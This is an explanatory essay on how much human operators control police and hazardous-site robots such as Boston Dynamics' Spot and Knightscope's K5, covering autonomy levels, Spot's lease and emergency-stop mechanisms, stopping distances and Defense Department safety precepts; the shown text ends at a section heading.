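# Human control of remotely operated robots in police and hazardous-site work

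## Remotely operated robots and who uses them

A remotely operated robot is a machine that a person drives from a distance, over a cable or radio link, while watching the pictures and readings from its sensors. Bomb squads, tactical police teams, nuclear sites and hazardous-materials crews use them to look or reach into places where a person could get hurt. The best-known current model is Spot, a four-legged machine about the size of a German shepherd, made by the Massachusetts company Boston Dynamics.

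In O'Brien and Kelleher's 2021 Associated Press story *Robotic police dogs*, Marjolein Smit, director of the Dutch national police's special operations unit, said of the unit's Spot robot, "It doesn't think for itself." Smit explained that it goes left or stops when an operator tells it to. Earlier that year, the unit had sent the robot into the site of a deadly drug-lab explosion to check for dangerous chemicals. The same story, which The Christian Science Monitor ran as *All bite and no bark?*, also reports that the operator only has to give Spot a direction for it to climb stairs or cross rough ground. Smit's description therefore applies to where the robot goes, but onboard software works out where each foot lands.

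Reporters have described this robot's autonomy in different ways. The Associated Press story called it "remote-controlled". The Los Angeles Times' *See Spot spy?* (2022) said it had a "semiautonomous operating system". Kelly (2025), in *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing*, wrote that it can operate autonomously in many cases but still relies on people to make decisions. Each description fits some of what the robot does.

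### Degrees of human control

In remote operation, or teleoperation, a person controls a machine from a distance by sending commands and receiving sensor data. The operator is whoever has control at a given moment. Sheridan (1989), an MIT engineer whose work shaped the field, described teleoperation as extending human sensing and handling through a communication link to artificial sensors and actuators (motors and other parts that produce movement). Sheridan's list of uses already included policing, firefighting and nuclear power.

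In *Telesystems*, the roboticist Robin Murphy (2019) divides such a system into seven parts. The operator has a display and a control device, and a communication link connects them to the robot. The robot has its own controller, sensors, a power supply and effectors, the parts that act on the world, such as wheels, legs or a gripper. The remaining terms describe how the work is divided between the robot's controller and the operator's mind.

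To get a robot with an arm through a closed door using a joystick, the operator controls every step: driving up, lining up the gripper, turning the handle, pulling, and steering through the gap. This is the simplest form of remote operation. Murphy calls it manual control when the operator cannot see the robot directly and has to work from its sensors. Murphy still allows for a small inner loop of software, such as the one that keeps a drone steady in the air.

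In shared control, the operator's command and the robot's own calculation together determine the movement. For example, when the operator pushes the stick towards a doorway, the robot's sensors detect the door frame and the software adjusts the path to avoid it. Typically the operator controls the deliberate part of the movement while the robot handles quick reactions.

An operator who gives a single "open door" command has moved to supervisory control, in which a person sets the goal and can intervene while the machine carries out the steps. In the late 1970s, a laboratory at MIT was already developing an arm that, at the press of one button, would take a nut off a bolt, drop it in a box and hand control back to the operator. Some writers, including Murphy, use "supervisory control" for the whole range from joystick control to autonomy, but the narrower sense distinguishes the cases better.

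The last way to get a robot through the door is to have it repeat a recorded route. Someone leads the robot through the building once, and it later makes the same trip and opens the door with nobody at the controls. This is automation, the general term for a machine doing by itself what a person would otherwise do. Autonomy is the narrower case in which the machine selects an action from what it senses, without a command for that action. If the robot senses a chair in the corridor and picks a way round it, the detour is autonomous even though a person chose the route. In 2021 Spot could manage such trips only on a route it had memorised, and only if it met few unexpected obstacles, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

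The phrase "human in the loop" means little unless the action is named. A person is in the loop for an action when it cannot happen until that person commands or approves it. The joystick driver is in the loop for every turn of the door handle. Someone who presses "open door" is in the loop for opening the door, but not for the grip or the pull. When the robot follows a recorded route, nobody is in the loop at the door unless the software stops there and waits for approval.

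Real missions mix these arrangements. An operator might drive the robot to a door with a joystick, let the software open it, and then take back control, which engineers call traded control. Murphy plays down the distinctions between arrangements because they often shift in the middle of a mission. That is sensible for an operator, but the shifts make the distinctions matter more to anyone judging an assurance about human control, since it may be true one minute and false the next.

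*Regulating Police Robots* (2023), a study of how police use robots, adopts a common definition of a robot as a mechanical object that takes in the world, processes what it senses and acts on the result. This covers both teleoperated drones and machines that need no driver. Lawyers and engineers know the definition as "sense-think-act", so by this definition every robot thinks, if only in the sense that it processes data. Smit's remark is best read as denying the larger claim that the robot picks its own goals.

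Engineers have long tried to put numbers on these differences. The best-known attempt comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Their scale has ten levels, and in its usual form it runs like this:

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything |
| 2–4 | The computer offers options, then a shortlist, then a single suggestion |
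| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7–9 | The computer acts, and tells the person afterwards: always, on request, or when it selects to |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts without regard to the person |

A human is in the loop, in the strict sense, only up to level 5, because at level 6 the action goes ahead if the human does not respond.

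The scale's main weakness is that it can lead people to give a whole machine one number. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying the action out. A system can be highly automatic in one class and almost manual in another. One robot can also operate at different levels for different jobs. When Spot walks, software places the feet without operator input, which is near the top of the scale. The level for grasping varies because the operator can pick up an object manually, semi-autonomously or fully autonomously, as an employee explains in Boston Dynamics' recorded webinar *Multi Mission Robotics for Public Safety*. If a bomb technician alone decides when to fire a disruptor (a tool that breaks up a bomb without setting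 it off), the use of force is at level 1.

### From linked arms to legs

Remote handling grew out of nuclear work. In the late 1940s, Raymond Goertz and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory built pairs of linked arms for handling radioactive material in heavily shielded rooms called hot cells. The operator moved one arm on the safe side of the wall, and a second arm inside the cell copied the motion. Early versions linked the arms mechanically. Electric versions followed in the 1950s, with motors that also passed some of the force back to the operator's hand.

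The first widely used bomb disposal robot dates from 1972, when Lieutenant-Colonel Peter Miller adapted the chassis of an electric wheelbarrow for British Army teams in Northern Ireland. Until then, a technician had to walk up to a bomb and take it apart by hand. The Wheelbarrow, as the army named it, could carry a device that fires a jet of water into a bomb's circuitry with a low risk of setting the bomb off. The army lost more than 400 of these robots in operations, and in some of those cases a technician would presumably have been beside the bomb instead. The army retired the Wheelbarrow in 2019.

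American police bomb squads have relied on ground robots since the 1980s, and the machines became much more common in the early 2000s, Murphy told Kelly. Most run on tracks or wheels. Two familiar types are the Andros, made by the American company Remotec, and the PackBot, a portable robot that iRobot originally developed. An operator can use a PackBot to inspect a suspicious package or to talk to a hostage-taker through its audio system. Las Vegas police have a similar machine, the T5, with three cameras, a speaker, a microphone and a claw. A detective told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that it has survived gunfire, a push down the stairs, flooding and gas (*Metro puts crime-fighting robot on display*).

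Driving the older machines takes skill. Matt Montecalvo, who worked on bomb-disposal robots for about 13 years before joining Boston Dynamics, says in the company's webinar that operators traditionally controlled every part of the robot's movement. To climb stairs, they had to adjust its flippers while keeping it balanced. He estimates that new operators needed three to five days of training on those robots, compared with one or two on Spot. These are a vendor's figures, but a plausible reason for the difference is that software now does work the driver used to do.

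Spot's legs let it cross rubble that would stop a tracked robot, and New York responders sent one into a collapsed parking garage that was too dangerous for firefighters. The robot weighs 75 pounds bare and about 100 with its usual equipment, and a battery lasts around 90 minutes. The operator holds a tablet that resembles a video game controller and watches live video from the robot's cameras. An optional arm reaches about a metre. Spot starts at around $100,000, and the Massachusetts State Police paid about $250,000 for each of its two, including add-ons. Murphy, speaking to Kelly, questioned whether the extra mobility is worth the cost and complexity.

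### How many there are

About 500 Spots were in use worldwide in mid-2021. By November 2025 there were roughly 2,000, and more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams (tactical police units) in the United States and Canada were using them. Both 2025 figures come from Boston Dynamics, as reported by Kelly, and don't measure how often the robots are deployed. Most buyers are still industrial firms, such as manufacturers and utilities. Outside North America, Italy's national police have the robot, and Boston Dynamics supplies it to the Dutch Ministry of Defence for bomb disposal.

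Legged robots are still a small share of the robots police own. In late 2022 the Los Angeles police had 11 wheeled or tracked robots and five drones, and were seeking their first legged robot, a Spot. In Las Vegas, only nine people in the police department know how to operate the robots, and the team has sent one on every SWAT call it has had, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal.

The robots do a variety of jobs. In Massachusetts in 2024, Spot helped assess a chemical waste accident at a middle school, and in a separate incident police used it to corner a man who had taken his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers. Crews also fit the robot with chemical and radiation sensors and walk it around large public events. Honolulu police spent about $150,000 of pandemic relief money on a Spot that took temperatures at a tent city for homeless people. New York's police returned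 their Spot in 2021, after an outcry over its appearance at a public housing building, but later bought two.

Purchases have continued through 2026. Seattle's bomb squad introduced a Spot in November that technicians can operate from up to a mile away, according to KIRO 7's *Seattle Police unveil new 4-legged robot for arson, bomb investigations* (2026). Some of the squad's existing robots are nearly 20 years old, so the squad will probably use old and new machines together for some time.

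The most contested buyer is US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Contract records in Scripps News' *New records detail ICE’s plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* show that it has committed $1.3 million to four Spots and their accessories, including sensors for radiation and toxic gas. The agency says it wants to inspect border tunnels, among other places. It has not disclosed when or where it will deploy the robots, or what training agents will get. In an assurance similar to Smit's, ICE told reporters for NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass* (2026) that the robot is an additional safety tool and does not replace human judgement.

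## Why remote operation is treated as a form of safety

Officials who call a remotely operated robot safe may mean that it goes up to the bomb, the gunman or the radiation source while the person stays away (safety by distance), or that it does only what its operator tells it to do (safety by command). Smit's remark that Spot doesn't think for itself was about command. Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, was talking about distance when he described a building with an armed person inside: "instead of sending police in there, you send Digidog in there" (Matthews, 2023, *Eric Adams hails arrival of robot police dog called ‘creepy’*). Digidog is the New York police's name for Spot.

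### Distance does not need an operator

Police buy these robots mainly to keep officers away from danger. The robots do provide that benefit, but it doesn't depend on a human steering them. A robot that navigated a building by itself would keep officers just as far from a gunman, and might keep them further away, because an operator has to stay within range of the robot's signal. Under the New York Police Department's current policy, *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), operators remain at the scene throughout. One of the robots it covers, a small tracked model called Avatar, has a range of about 300 metres.

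Distance also protects only the people who stay away from the robot. Hostages, suspects, neighbours and any officers who follow it inside may be right next to a heavy machine with strong motors. In its user guide for Spot, Boston Dynamics tells people to stay at least two metres away and to assume that the robot may move unexpectedly at any time. In *DOI’s Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024), the New York City Department of Investigation, the city's anti-corruption watchdog, criticised the police for leaving such warnings out of their published policy. People near the robot need it to move as its operator intends, so only safety by command gives a reason to keep a person at the controls.

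Keeping operators at a distance and having robots that respond reliably are different kinds of safety, and it is easy to credit one with the other's successes. For example, the British Army's lost Wheelbarrow robots are good evidence that distance protects operators, but they do not show how reliably the robots responded to commands.

### The argument in five premises

Officials rarely spell out the argument for safety by command. Set out in full, it needs five premises:

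1. The robot moves only on valid commands. Any case of uncommanded motion, meaning movement that no valid operator command called for, counts against this. So does a stranger taking over the radio link.
2. The robot becomes safe if the link fails. A safe state is one that poses acceptable risk in the robot's present surroundings, so stopping may not be enough. A robot that lost its signal on a staircase and fell on someone would be a counterexample.
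3. The operator knows enough to command well. This fails if operators working from camera pictures often misjudge where the robot is or what is beside it, because an obedient robot will carry out the mistake.
4. Little remains for software to decide between the command and the act. The premise is false if software makes choices that matter to people nearby, such as how closely to pass them. A long delay does similar damage, since the scene may have changed by the time the robot moves.
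5. An identifiable person answers for each act. An injury would refute this if the operator, the supervisor, the department and the manufacturer could each blame another, and no record could settle the matter.

If all five conditions hold, the robot does what an informed and accountable person wants, and otherwise stops without hurting anyone. It is still only as safe as that person's judgement. Dallas police deliberately used a bomb robot to kill a gunman in 2016, so the argument does not resolve the objection that distance makes force easier to use.

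The NYPD's 2026 policy comes close to an official argument that remote operation is a form of safety. A trained operator directs the robot's movement and keeps continuous control. The radio link is encrypted, and only authorised users can log in to the control software. A log records the operator and the member of the force who authorised the deployment.

The policy is weaker on other points. Under the heading "Autonomous Operation", the NYPD states only that trained personnel operate the robots manually. That describes how officers use the robots, but the machines can do more. According to the New York City Department of Investigation, the two Spots the NYPD bought in 2023 were a model that Boston Dynamics had earlier advertised with unlimited use of Autowalk, a feature for recording and repeating routes. The policy also lists signal loss among the things that can make a robot fall. Because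 the police keep no video or sensor data from these robots, the log can show who was in control but not whether the robot did what that person commanded.

### Why the work suits an operator

Bomb and hazard calls are rare. In *Robot Dogs for Surveillance and Policing*, a University of Michigan memo, Pusic and Garon (2024) call bomb scares and hostage situations "extremely rare" and cite this as a reason not to buy expensive robots widely. By May 2024, New York had sent out a Spot robot five times, three times in 2021 and twice in 2023. One of those was the fire department's parking-garage search.

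The calls also differ from one another, which is a problem for software that learns from examples. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, said in 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* that AI decision systems do well in narrow circumstances but can perform "miserably" outside their training data. A technician can at least reason about a device that nobody has seen before. The case for human control is stronger for judging a strange package than for climbing stairs, which a manufacturer can rehearse thousands of times. Operators also have few real calls to learn from, because such calls are rare.

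Some mistakes are also harder to correct than others. A robot that takes a wrong turn in a corridor can usually turn back, but a technician who fires a disruptor at the wrong part of a bomb may not get another try. It makes sense to require a person's approval before an action if nobody can correct an error afterwards. This is a good reason to keep a human in the loop for firing the disruptor, but a much weaker reason to have someone steer every metre of the approach.

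The law gives officers, not machines, the authority to use force, and the rules on when they may do so assume that a person is judging the threat. As long as an officer controls the robot, a department can treat it as that officer's tool. *Regulating Police Robots* describes force as a core function of policing and predicts that robots equipped to use it will require a systematic rethinking of use-of-force rules.

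Some in the industry also want responsibility to stay with people. Troy McCanna, chief security officer at the security-robot company Robotic Assistance Devices, said in *Brace Yourself, Robot Cops May Be Coming to a Police Force* (Becher, 2025) that responsibility "always stays with the human chain of command". A robot company has an interest in that view because it seems to leave the buyer responsible.

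### Public acceptance and New York's robot dog

Officials may also hope that the public will accept a robot more readily if a person is driving it, but New York's experience suggests that having an operator is not enough to win public acceptance.

The NYPD leased a Spot robot in 2020, under a contract worth about $94,000, and presented it to the public that December. In February 2021 a video of the robot at a hostage call in the Bronx spread widely, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called it a "robotic surveillance ground drone". In April officers brought it to a domestic incident at a public housing building in Manhattan, where it stayed on standby. The department cancelled the contract on 22 April, four months early, according to CBS News' *NYPD Ends Contract With 'Digidog' Early After Public Backlash*. WGBH's *Creepy Robot Dog Loses Job With New York Police Department* (2021)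 quotes a spokesperson for then-mayor Bill de Blasio, who described the robot as "creepy, alienating".

Critics objected to the cost, surveillance, and what looked like military equipment in poor neighbourhoods. These objections did not depend on the robot acting by itself, so assuring critics that a person controlled it could not have answered them.

In any case, the police had not made clear to residents how much the operator controlled. On 11 April, the final version of the NYPD's *Situational Awareness Cameras* (2021), the policy that then covered the robot, dropped a statement that the devices did not use artificial intelligence, after members of the public had pointed out that the term has no standard definition in the industry. Three days later, Police Magazine's *NYPD Criticized Over Use of Robot Dog* (2021), drawing on what the department had told a television station, described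 the robot as having artificial intelligence "allowing it to move on its own".

Adams reversed the decision in April 2023. The city bought two Spots and supporting technology with roughly $750,000 in forfeited assets, according to Pusic and Garon. The robot was remotely operated both times, so a difference in human control can't explain the change. Adams had since become mayor, and he blamed the earlier retreat on "a few loud people". Matthews reported that critics again complained about the money and that one called the new devices "a knockoff RoboCop".

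The New York City police at first covered the robots under their policy for cameras. The city's Department of Investigation objected that a machine able to open doors and move objects was much more than a camera, and recommended a separate policy. The police published one in February 2026, after the city amended its surveillance law. It bans the robots from carrying weapons or being used for surveillance, routine patrol or crowd control.

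Those limits address the complaints of 2021 more directly than the presence of an operator does. Ryan Calo, a robotics-law professor at the University of Washington, likewise told Kelly that he favours using robots in situations police have specified beforehand in writing. He warned that overuse would damage ties between police and the public.

### A patrol robot without a driver

On the same day in 2023, New York announced a very different robot, the K5, made by the California company Knightscope. It is an egg-shaped machine on wheels, about five feet tall and around 400 pounds. It patrols a set route without anyone steering it and carries cameras and a button for calling help.

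Police in Huntington Park, near Los Angeles, put a K5 robot in a public park in June 2019. When a fight broke out nearby, a visitor named Cogo Guebara ran to the robot and pressed its alert button several times. The robot's recorded voice told her to step out of the way. Her companion called 911, and about 15 minutes later an ambulance crew took away a woman with a bleeding head. Meanwhile, the robot continued along its route, playing a tune and reminding visitors to keep the park clean. The police chief explained in NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019) that the button did not yet connect to his department. Calls went to Knightscope, and only Knightscope could watch the live video.

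The robot's navigation worked that day, but it had no connection to anyone with the authority to send help. An operator watching the scene could have called an officer, which is one advantage of Spot's arrangement. But a K5 whose button rang at the police station could also have reached an officer, without anyone driving it. The case is therefore better evidence for connecting a robot to a responsible person than for having that person steer it.

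Knightscope stated in *What Happened in Huntington Park?* (2020) that the button now reached police dispatchers. The company also published police figures for June to December, before and after the robot arrived. Crime and incident reports in the park fell from 48 to 26, while arrests rose from 11 to 14, which Knightscope advertises as a 27% increase. These figures can't show that the robot caused the changes, because there was no second park for comparison and construction had closed part of the robot's path in 2019.

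In New York, the K5 worked from midnight to 6 a.m. in the Times Square subway station. Mayor Adams promised that it would eventually go on "solo patrol", according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Makes Public Safety-Related Announcement* (2023). During the trial, two officers had to accompany it at all times, Police1 reported. Officials said the officers were there to answer the public's questions. The city retired the robot in February 2024, before it had patrolled alone.

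Other sites had trouble with the robot's movement. In 2016 a K5 ran over a toddler's foot at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley. Knightscope said the robot had veered to avoid the child, who ran backwards into it. At San Antonio's airport in 2024, a K5 struggled to find its way around and responded slowly to door alarms. 404 Media reported that at least 13 of 21 security-robot programmes since 2015 have ended, most of them Knightscope's. Cancelled contracts are weak evidence about safety, because a customer may drop a robot that is harmless but not useful. But they suggest that driving a fixed route is only a small part of a guard's job.

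### The case for more autonomy

Some of the best-known advocates of giving robots more autonomy also insist on human responsibility. In *Beyond Asimov*, Murphy and Woods (2009) proposed three laws to replace those in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. The first forbids people to deploy a robot unless the whole system of humans and machines meets the highest legal and professional standards. The second requires the robot to respond to people according to their roles.

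Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* explains that under the third law, a robot needs enough "situated autonomy" to protect its existence, provided that control can pass smoothly between it and people. *Science Fiction’s Robotics Laws Need Reality Check* gives the example of a Mars rover, which should not drive off a cliff unless its operators specifically tell it to. The same reasoning applies to a robot on a staircase. If it slips, balance software can react long before an operator notices the picture tilting. Software can also stop a robot that its operator is steering into a wall, so some autonomy protects against the operator's mistakes.

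This creates a problem for the argument for safety by command, because a robot that has lost its link must respond without a command. Stopping every time requires only simple automation, but if the safe response depends on the surroundings, the robot has to sense them and choose an action. Making the second premise true may therefore make the fourth less true, because software determines more of the robot's behaviour.

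Murphy and Woods also weaken the link between direct control and responsibility. They use "operational morality" to describe how a robot's actions trace back to decisions by the people who make, commission, deploy and handle it. On this view, someone must answer for a robot however autonomous it is. A defender of remote operation can reply that one operator's command is easier to trace than hundreds of design decisions. That is a fair point about evidence, but it helps only if the command was recorded.

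The case for autonomy is strongest where the route is known, the task repeats and a person can correct mistakes later, as in a daily check for gas leaks at an industrial plant. It is weaker where the right action looks like an error. In a 2024 hotel standoff in Texas that Becher describes, police used a bomb-squad robot to pin down an armed man. Software built to avoid collisions might have blocked that action. A bomb technician may also decide to sacrifice the robot. Software that protects the robot is useful in such work only if the operator can override it quickly.

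## How a robot is made to act only on operator commands

The first premise of safety by command is that the robot moves only on valid commands. Engineers support this premise with a series of checks between the operator's controls and the motors. Boston Dynamics describes Spot's checks in its documents for developers who write their own control software, so readers can trace a single command from the operator's thumb to the robot's legs.

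### From thumbstick to motor

When an operator pushes a thumbstick to send Spot down a corridor, a control program on the tablet turns the stick's position into a message about which way to walk and how fast. In the usual start-up sequence, set out in Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*, the program must log in, synchronise its clock with the robot's, take ownership of the robot, satisfy a software emergency stop and switch on the motors before it can send that message.

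Logging in keeps out anyone who lacks the password. Start-up code from UW Robot Learning, a university research group, does this with one line containing a username and a password. The robot can check the password but can't verify who typed it, so a login shared by a whole squad would not identify the driver.

The tablet's clock and the robot's clock have to agree because commands can expire. If the tablet's clock ran two seconds ahead of the robot's, a command that should last half a second would last two and a half. If it ran two seconds behind, the same command would already have expired when it arrived.

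The next requirement is ownership, which Boston Dynamics calls a lease. According to the company's *Lease Service*, each part of the robot can have only one owner at a time. Every movement command carries a copy of the sender's lease, which the robot's software compares with the newest one it has on record. If the sender isn't the owner, or its lease is out of date, the software rejects the command and returns an error that gives the reason.

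The comparison relies on numbers that increase with each new lease. Suppose the tablet holds lease 5 and a second program takes over with lease 6. The next time the operator pushes the stick, the robot ignores the tablet's message because it still carries the number 5. An owner can also lend its authority to another program by adding a second number, so the holder of lease 6 could lend it as [6, 1]. The software compares the first numbers first, so [6, 1] takes priority over [5, 13].

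A lease can cover the whole robot or only the legs, arm or gripper, so one program can control the legs while another controls the arm. Programs that only read information, such as camera images, don't need a lease, which lets a supervisor watch the video while someone else drives.

Boston Dynamics says leases are meant to keep accidental commands from disturbing the current owner. Keeping out an attacker depends instead on the login and the security of the radio link.

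The lease's owner is a program, not a person. In an example from Boston Dynamics, a program takes the lease from the tablet and lends it to Spot's navigation software, which lends it to the software that moves the robot. If the operator then pushes the thumbstick, the robot rejects the command because the tablet's lease is older. The robot is still following valid commands, but the person holding the tablet can't steer it. The lease system is good evidence that Spot accepts commands from only one controller at a time. Whether that controller is a human depends on which program holds the lease and what that program is doing.

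### The check-in that keeps the motors on

Owning the robot is not enough to power its motors, because Spot also has a software emergency stop. The stop works through programs that Boston Dynamics calls endpoints. Each endpoint must register with the robot and then keep checking in before a time limit runs out. If an endpoint misses its limit or sends a stop command, the robot cuts power to the motors. The standard tablet uses only one endpoint, according to *E-Stop*, a guide from DroneDeploy, which makes software for operating the robot.

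At each check-in, the robot sends a number, and the endpoint has to send it back with every binary digit flipped, so that 1011 becomes 0100. According to Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, a wrong answer does not reset the timer. A frozen program can't answer, and one that keeps repeating an old answer will get the next one wrong.

The rule for answering a check-in is public, and the program applies it automatically. A correct answer shows that the link works and that the program is running. The check-ins would continue even if the operator put the tablet down and walked away.

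The protection also depends on the time limit chosen by whoever sets up the system. A limit of a second or two would catch a dead link quickly. For the one endpoint that the robot's low-level firmware checks, the maximum is 65,530 seconds, or a little over 18 hours, and a limit near that would be almost useless for a robot whose battery lasts about 90 minutes.

Since version 3.3 of Spot's software, developers have been able to run the robot without this service. Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* describes a newer system of timers that they can use instead, which lets them choose what the robot does when check-ins stop. The software creates some timers automatically, but developers can remove them, and the robot can operate without any.

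This flexibility is useful to a factory that runs its own inspection software, but it means a police department cannot tell from the robot's model name which protections are active. A department that uses anything other than the standard tablet software should ask its supplier which checks are on and how long each time limit is.

### Taking control from someone else

Control of Spot can pass to another program when the lease's owner finishes and gives it back. The owner must also keep sending a keep-alive signal to retain its lease. If the signals stop for long enough, the lease becomes "stale" and another program may claim it. If the old owner reconnects before that claim, its lease becomes valid again.

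Third, another program can take the lease by force while the owner is still using it. Boston Dynamics reserves this for "a human who is aware of what they're taking control from".

Spot might be standing on a staircase, holding a heavy door open with its arm while an officer walks through. If a second operator who knows only that the robot is "busy" takes over and drives it back down the stairs, the door will swing shut on the officer. Spot will have passed every check and carried out the new operator's commands correctly, but that operator did not know what the robot was doing when they took over.

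There are still good reasons to allow forced takeovers. The first operator may be hurt, or a program may be driving the robot towards a hazard, and in either case it would be dangerous if nobody could take control from a connected owner.

The rule that only an informed human should take the lease by force is advice to developers, and a program can ignore it. The UW Robot Learning code takes the lease by force in a single line, which, according to the comment beside it, is the same as pressing "hijack" in the operator's interface. That may be fine in a laboratory where everyone can see the robot, but at a police scene safety would have to depend on training and on people talking to each other before one of them presses the button.

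### How far an expired command can carry a robot

The last protection before a command reaches the motors is its time limit. Boston Dynamics encourages developers to send short-lived commands and keep resending them, so that the robot stops if something goes wrong with the program. While the operator holds the stick forward, the tablet sends a stream of "keep walking" messages. If the stream is interrupted, the last message soon expires and the robot stops.

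The robot doesn't stop immediately. For example, it might be moving at 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. Each command might last 0.5 seconds, and the robot might brake at 2 metres per second squared. These numbers are illustrative, since Boston Dynamics lets the developer set how long a command lasts.

If the link fails just after a command arrives, the robot carries on at full speed until the command expires:

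1.6 m/s × 0.5 s = 0.8 m

It then brakes. The braking distance is the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration:

(1.6 m/s)² ÷ (2 × 2 m/s²) = 0.64 m

The robot therefore travels 1.44 metres in the 1.3 seconds after its last command. That is most of the two metres that Boston Dynamics tells people to keep between themselves and Spot. If the operator has to notice a problem and let go of the stick, the operator's reaction time adds to the delay.

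A shorter expiry time helps, but driving more slowly helps more:

| Speed | Command lasts | Distance before expiry | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m/s | 0.5 s | 0.80 m | 0.64 m | 1.44 m |
| 1.6 m/s | 0.25 s | 0.40 m | 0.64 m | 1.04 m |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.5 s | 0.40 m | 0.16 m | 0.56 m |

Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, because braking distance is proportional to the square of the speed. If each command expires too quickly, the robot will keep stopping and starting on a poor radio link, where messages often arrive late.

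For the first 0.8 metres in this example, the robot is still carrying out a valid command, even if the operator no longer wants the movement. A robot that fully satisfied the first premise could therefore still hit someone in that distance.

Spot also accepts commands to walk to a particular position, which may take much longer than some other commands. Boston Dynamics advises developers to have the program monitor the robot's progress during these walks.

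### Controls that depend on the operator's hand

None of these software checks detects whether a person is actually holding the controls. Machine-safety engineers have simpler devices for that.

With a hold-to-run control, a machine moves only while someone keeps the control pressed. On many lawnmowers, for example, the blade stops when the user lets go of the bar on the handle. A thumbstick that springs back to the centre works similarly on a robot, as long as the program stops sending movement commands when the operator releases the stick.

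An enabling switch is a separate switch that the operator has to hold while using the other controls. The robot can't move unless the switch is held, but holding it doesn't start any movement. On the handsets that technicians use to program industrial robot arms, the switch usually has three positions. It blocks movement when released, permits it when held halfway, and blocks it again when squeezed hard. The third position is there because a frightened person may clench the switch instead of letting go.

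If an operator fainted and dropped the controller, a hold-to-run control or an enabling switch would stop the robot. A keep-alive signal would not, because the controller would still be running and communicating with the robot. A careful design uses both kinds of protection because they cover different failures.

The next question is how the robot should stop. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

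- Category 0 cuts power to the motors immediately.
- Category 1 uses the motors to bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or category 1, because a category 2 stop leaves the motors able to start again. Under ISO 13850, resetting the emergency stop button must not by itself restart the machine.

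Spot's software stop has two settings that resemble the first two categories. One cuts power immediately, and the other has the robot try to stop and sit down before cutting it. Boston Dynamics encourages developers to use the second setting where possible, because a robot that loses power while standing will drop.

When Spot has an arm fitted, its safety stop is category 0, according to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Arm Safety and Operations Manual* (2025). The system may take up to 200 milliseconds to respond, and then the legs can no longer stand and the arm collapses. The company chose this type of stop because a stiff arm might flail, or the robot might fall on locked joints and take longer to come to rest. Operators should allow at least 1.2 metres in front of and behind the robot for a stop, and 2 metres on each side. The robot may tip over if it stops on a slope or staircase.

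Cutting the power is a sensible way to stop a wheeled robot on a flat floor, but a 40-kilogram robot that has to balance, such as Spot, will fall. Although the operator commanded the stop, nobody can control exactly where the robot's legs and arm end up. Anyone standing next to Spot on a staircase might be safer if it kept its balance for another second.

A wired emergency stop usually works by breaking a circuit, so a cut cable also stops the machine. A wireless button that sent a "stop" message would do nothing when the link was down, which may be when the operator needs it most. Designers therefore make the handset keep sending a signal that permits movement, and the machine stops when the signal ends. Spot's check-ins follow this principle.

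A drawback of a wireless stop is that interference can also stop the robot. A wireless stop also needs a backup on the robot for people nearby who don't have the handset. DroneDeploy notes that Spot has a physical stop button at the rear. The button cuts power to the motors, but someone has to come within arm's reach to press it.

### The Pentagon's safety precepts

The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) sets out what the department wants from its unmanned systems, for the people who buy, design and test them. It does not bind police departments, but it is a useful list of what safety engineers think can go wrong.

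The central precept is that designers should make an unmanned system fulfil "valid commands only from the control entity", meaning whoever or whatever has authority to control it. A command is valid if the system is allowed and able to carry it out in its current mode. The system should recognise an invalid command, report it and take a preset action instead, such as doing nothing. It should also take commands from only one authorised controller at a time.

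Spot's lease system largely limits the robot to its operator's commands. It rejects commands from anyone but the lease owner and reports the reason. But neither the lease nor the rule that a robot act only on operator commands can filter out an operator's mistake, because a mistaken command from the right controller is still valid.

The precept also allows controllers that are not people. In the US Department of Defense's definitions, a control entity can be a human or software, and only a human control entity counts as an operator. A robot that takes every command from a navigation program could therefore fully satisfy the precept. Spot's lease has the same gap, but here the Department wrote it into the definition on purpose.

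The department knew that human control was a weak point. *Unmanned System Safety Precepts* (Alex, 2018), a presentation on the draft, reported that the existing guidance let autonomous systems take over any function and did not ensure a human in the loop at any level. In response, the final guide advises that the human operator should always be able to take back authority delegated to AI.

However, some of the wording became weaker before publication. In the 2018 draft, the operator "must" be able to abort the mission, but in the 2021 guide, the operator "should" be able to, "if appropriate and feasible". The change may make sense for an underwater vehicle, which can be out of contact for hours, but it is hard to think of a situation where an abort button would be inappropriate for a police robot in a building.

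Another precept is that the operator should know, in every phase of the mission, when autonomous behaviour is in use. An operator who believes they are steering Spot by hand while a program is following a recorded route may let go of the thumbstick and expect the robot to stop. It will keep moving because the program is driving it. A clear on-screen sign of who or what is in control would prevent that mistake and take little effort to add.

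For handovers, the department wants the first operator to keep control until the second confirms receiving all the information needed to operate the system, and only then tell the second to take over. This is much stricter than a forced takeover of Spot's lease. A police team could adopt the same procedure over the radio without changing any software, and keep the forced takeover for emergencies.

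The guide is strictest about weapons. Firing should require at least two separate messages in the correct order, each from a separate action by the controller, so that one stray signal or accidental press can't set the weapon off. The same rule would suit a bomb squad's disruptor.

These are all recommendations. A programme may depart from them if it records its reasons, and the official responsible for accepting the risk should review the decision. The department also lists uncommanded movement, of which it had a recent example of its own, as a separate hazard to design against, alongside lost links and cyberattacks.

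### SWORDS, the armed robot that moved without a command

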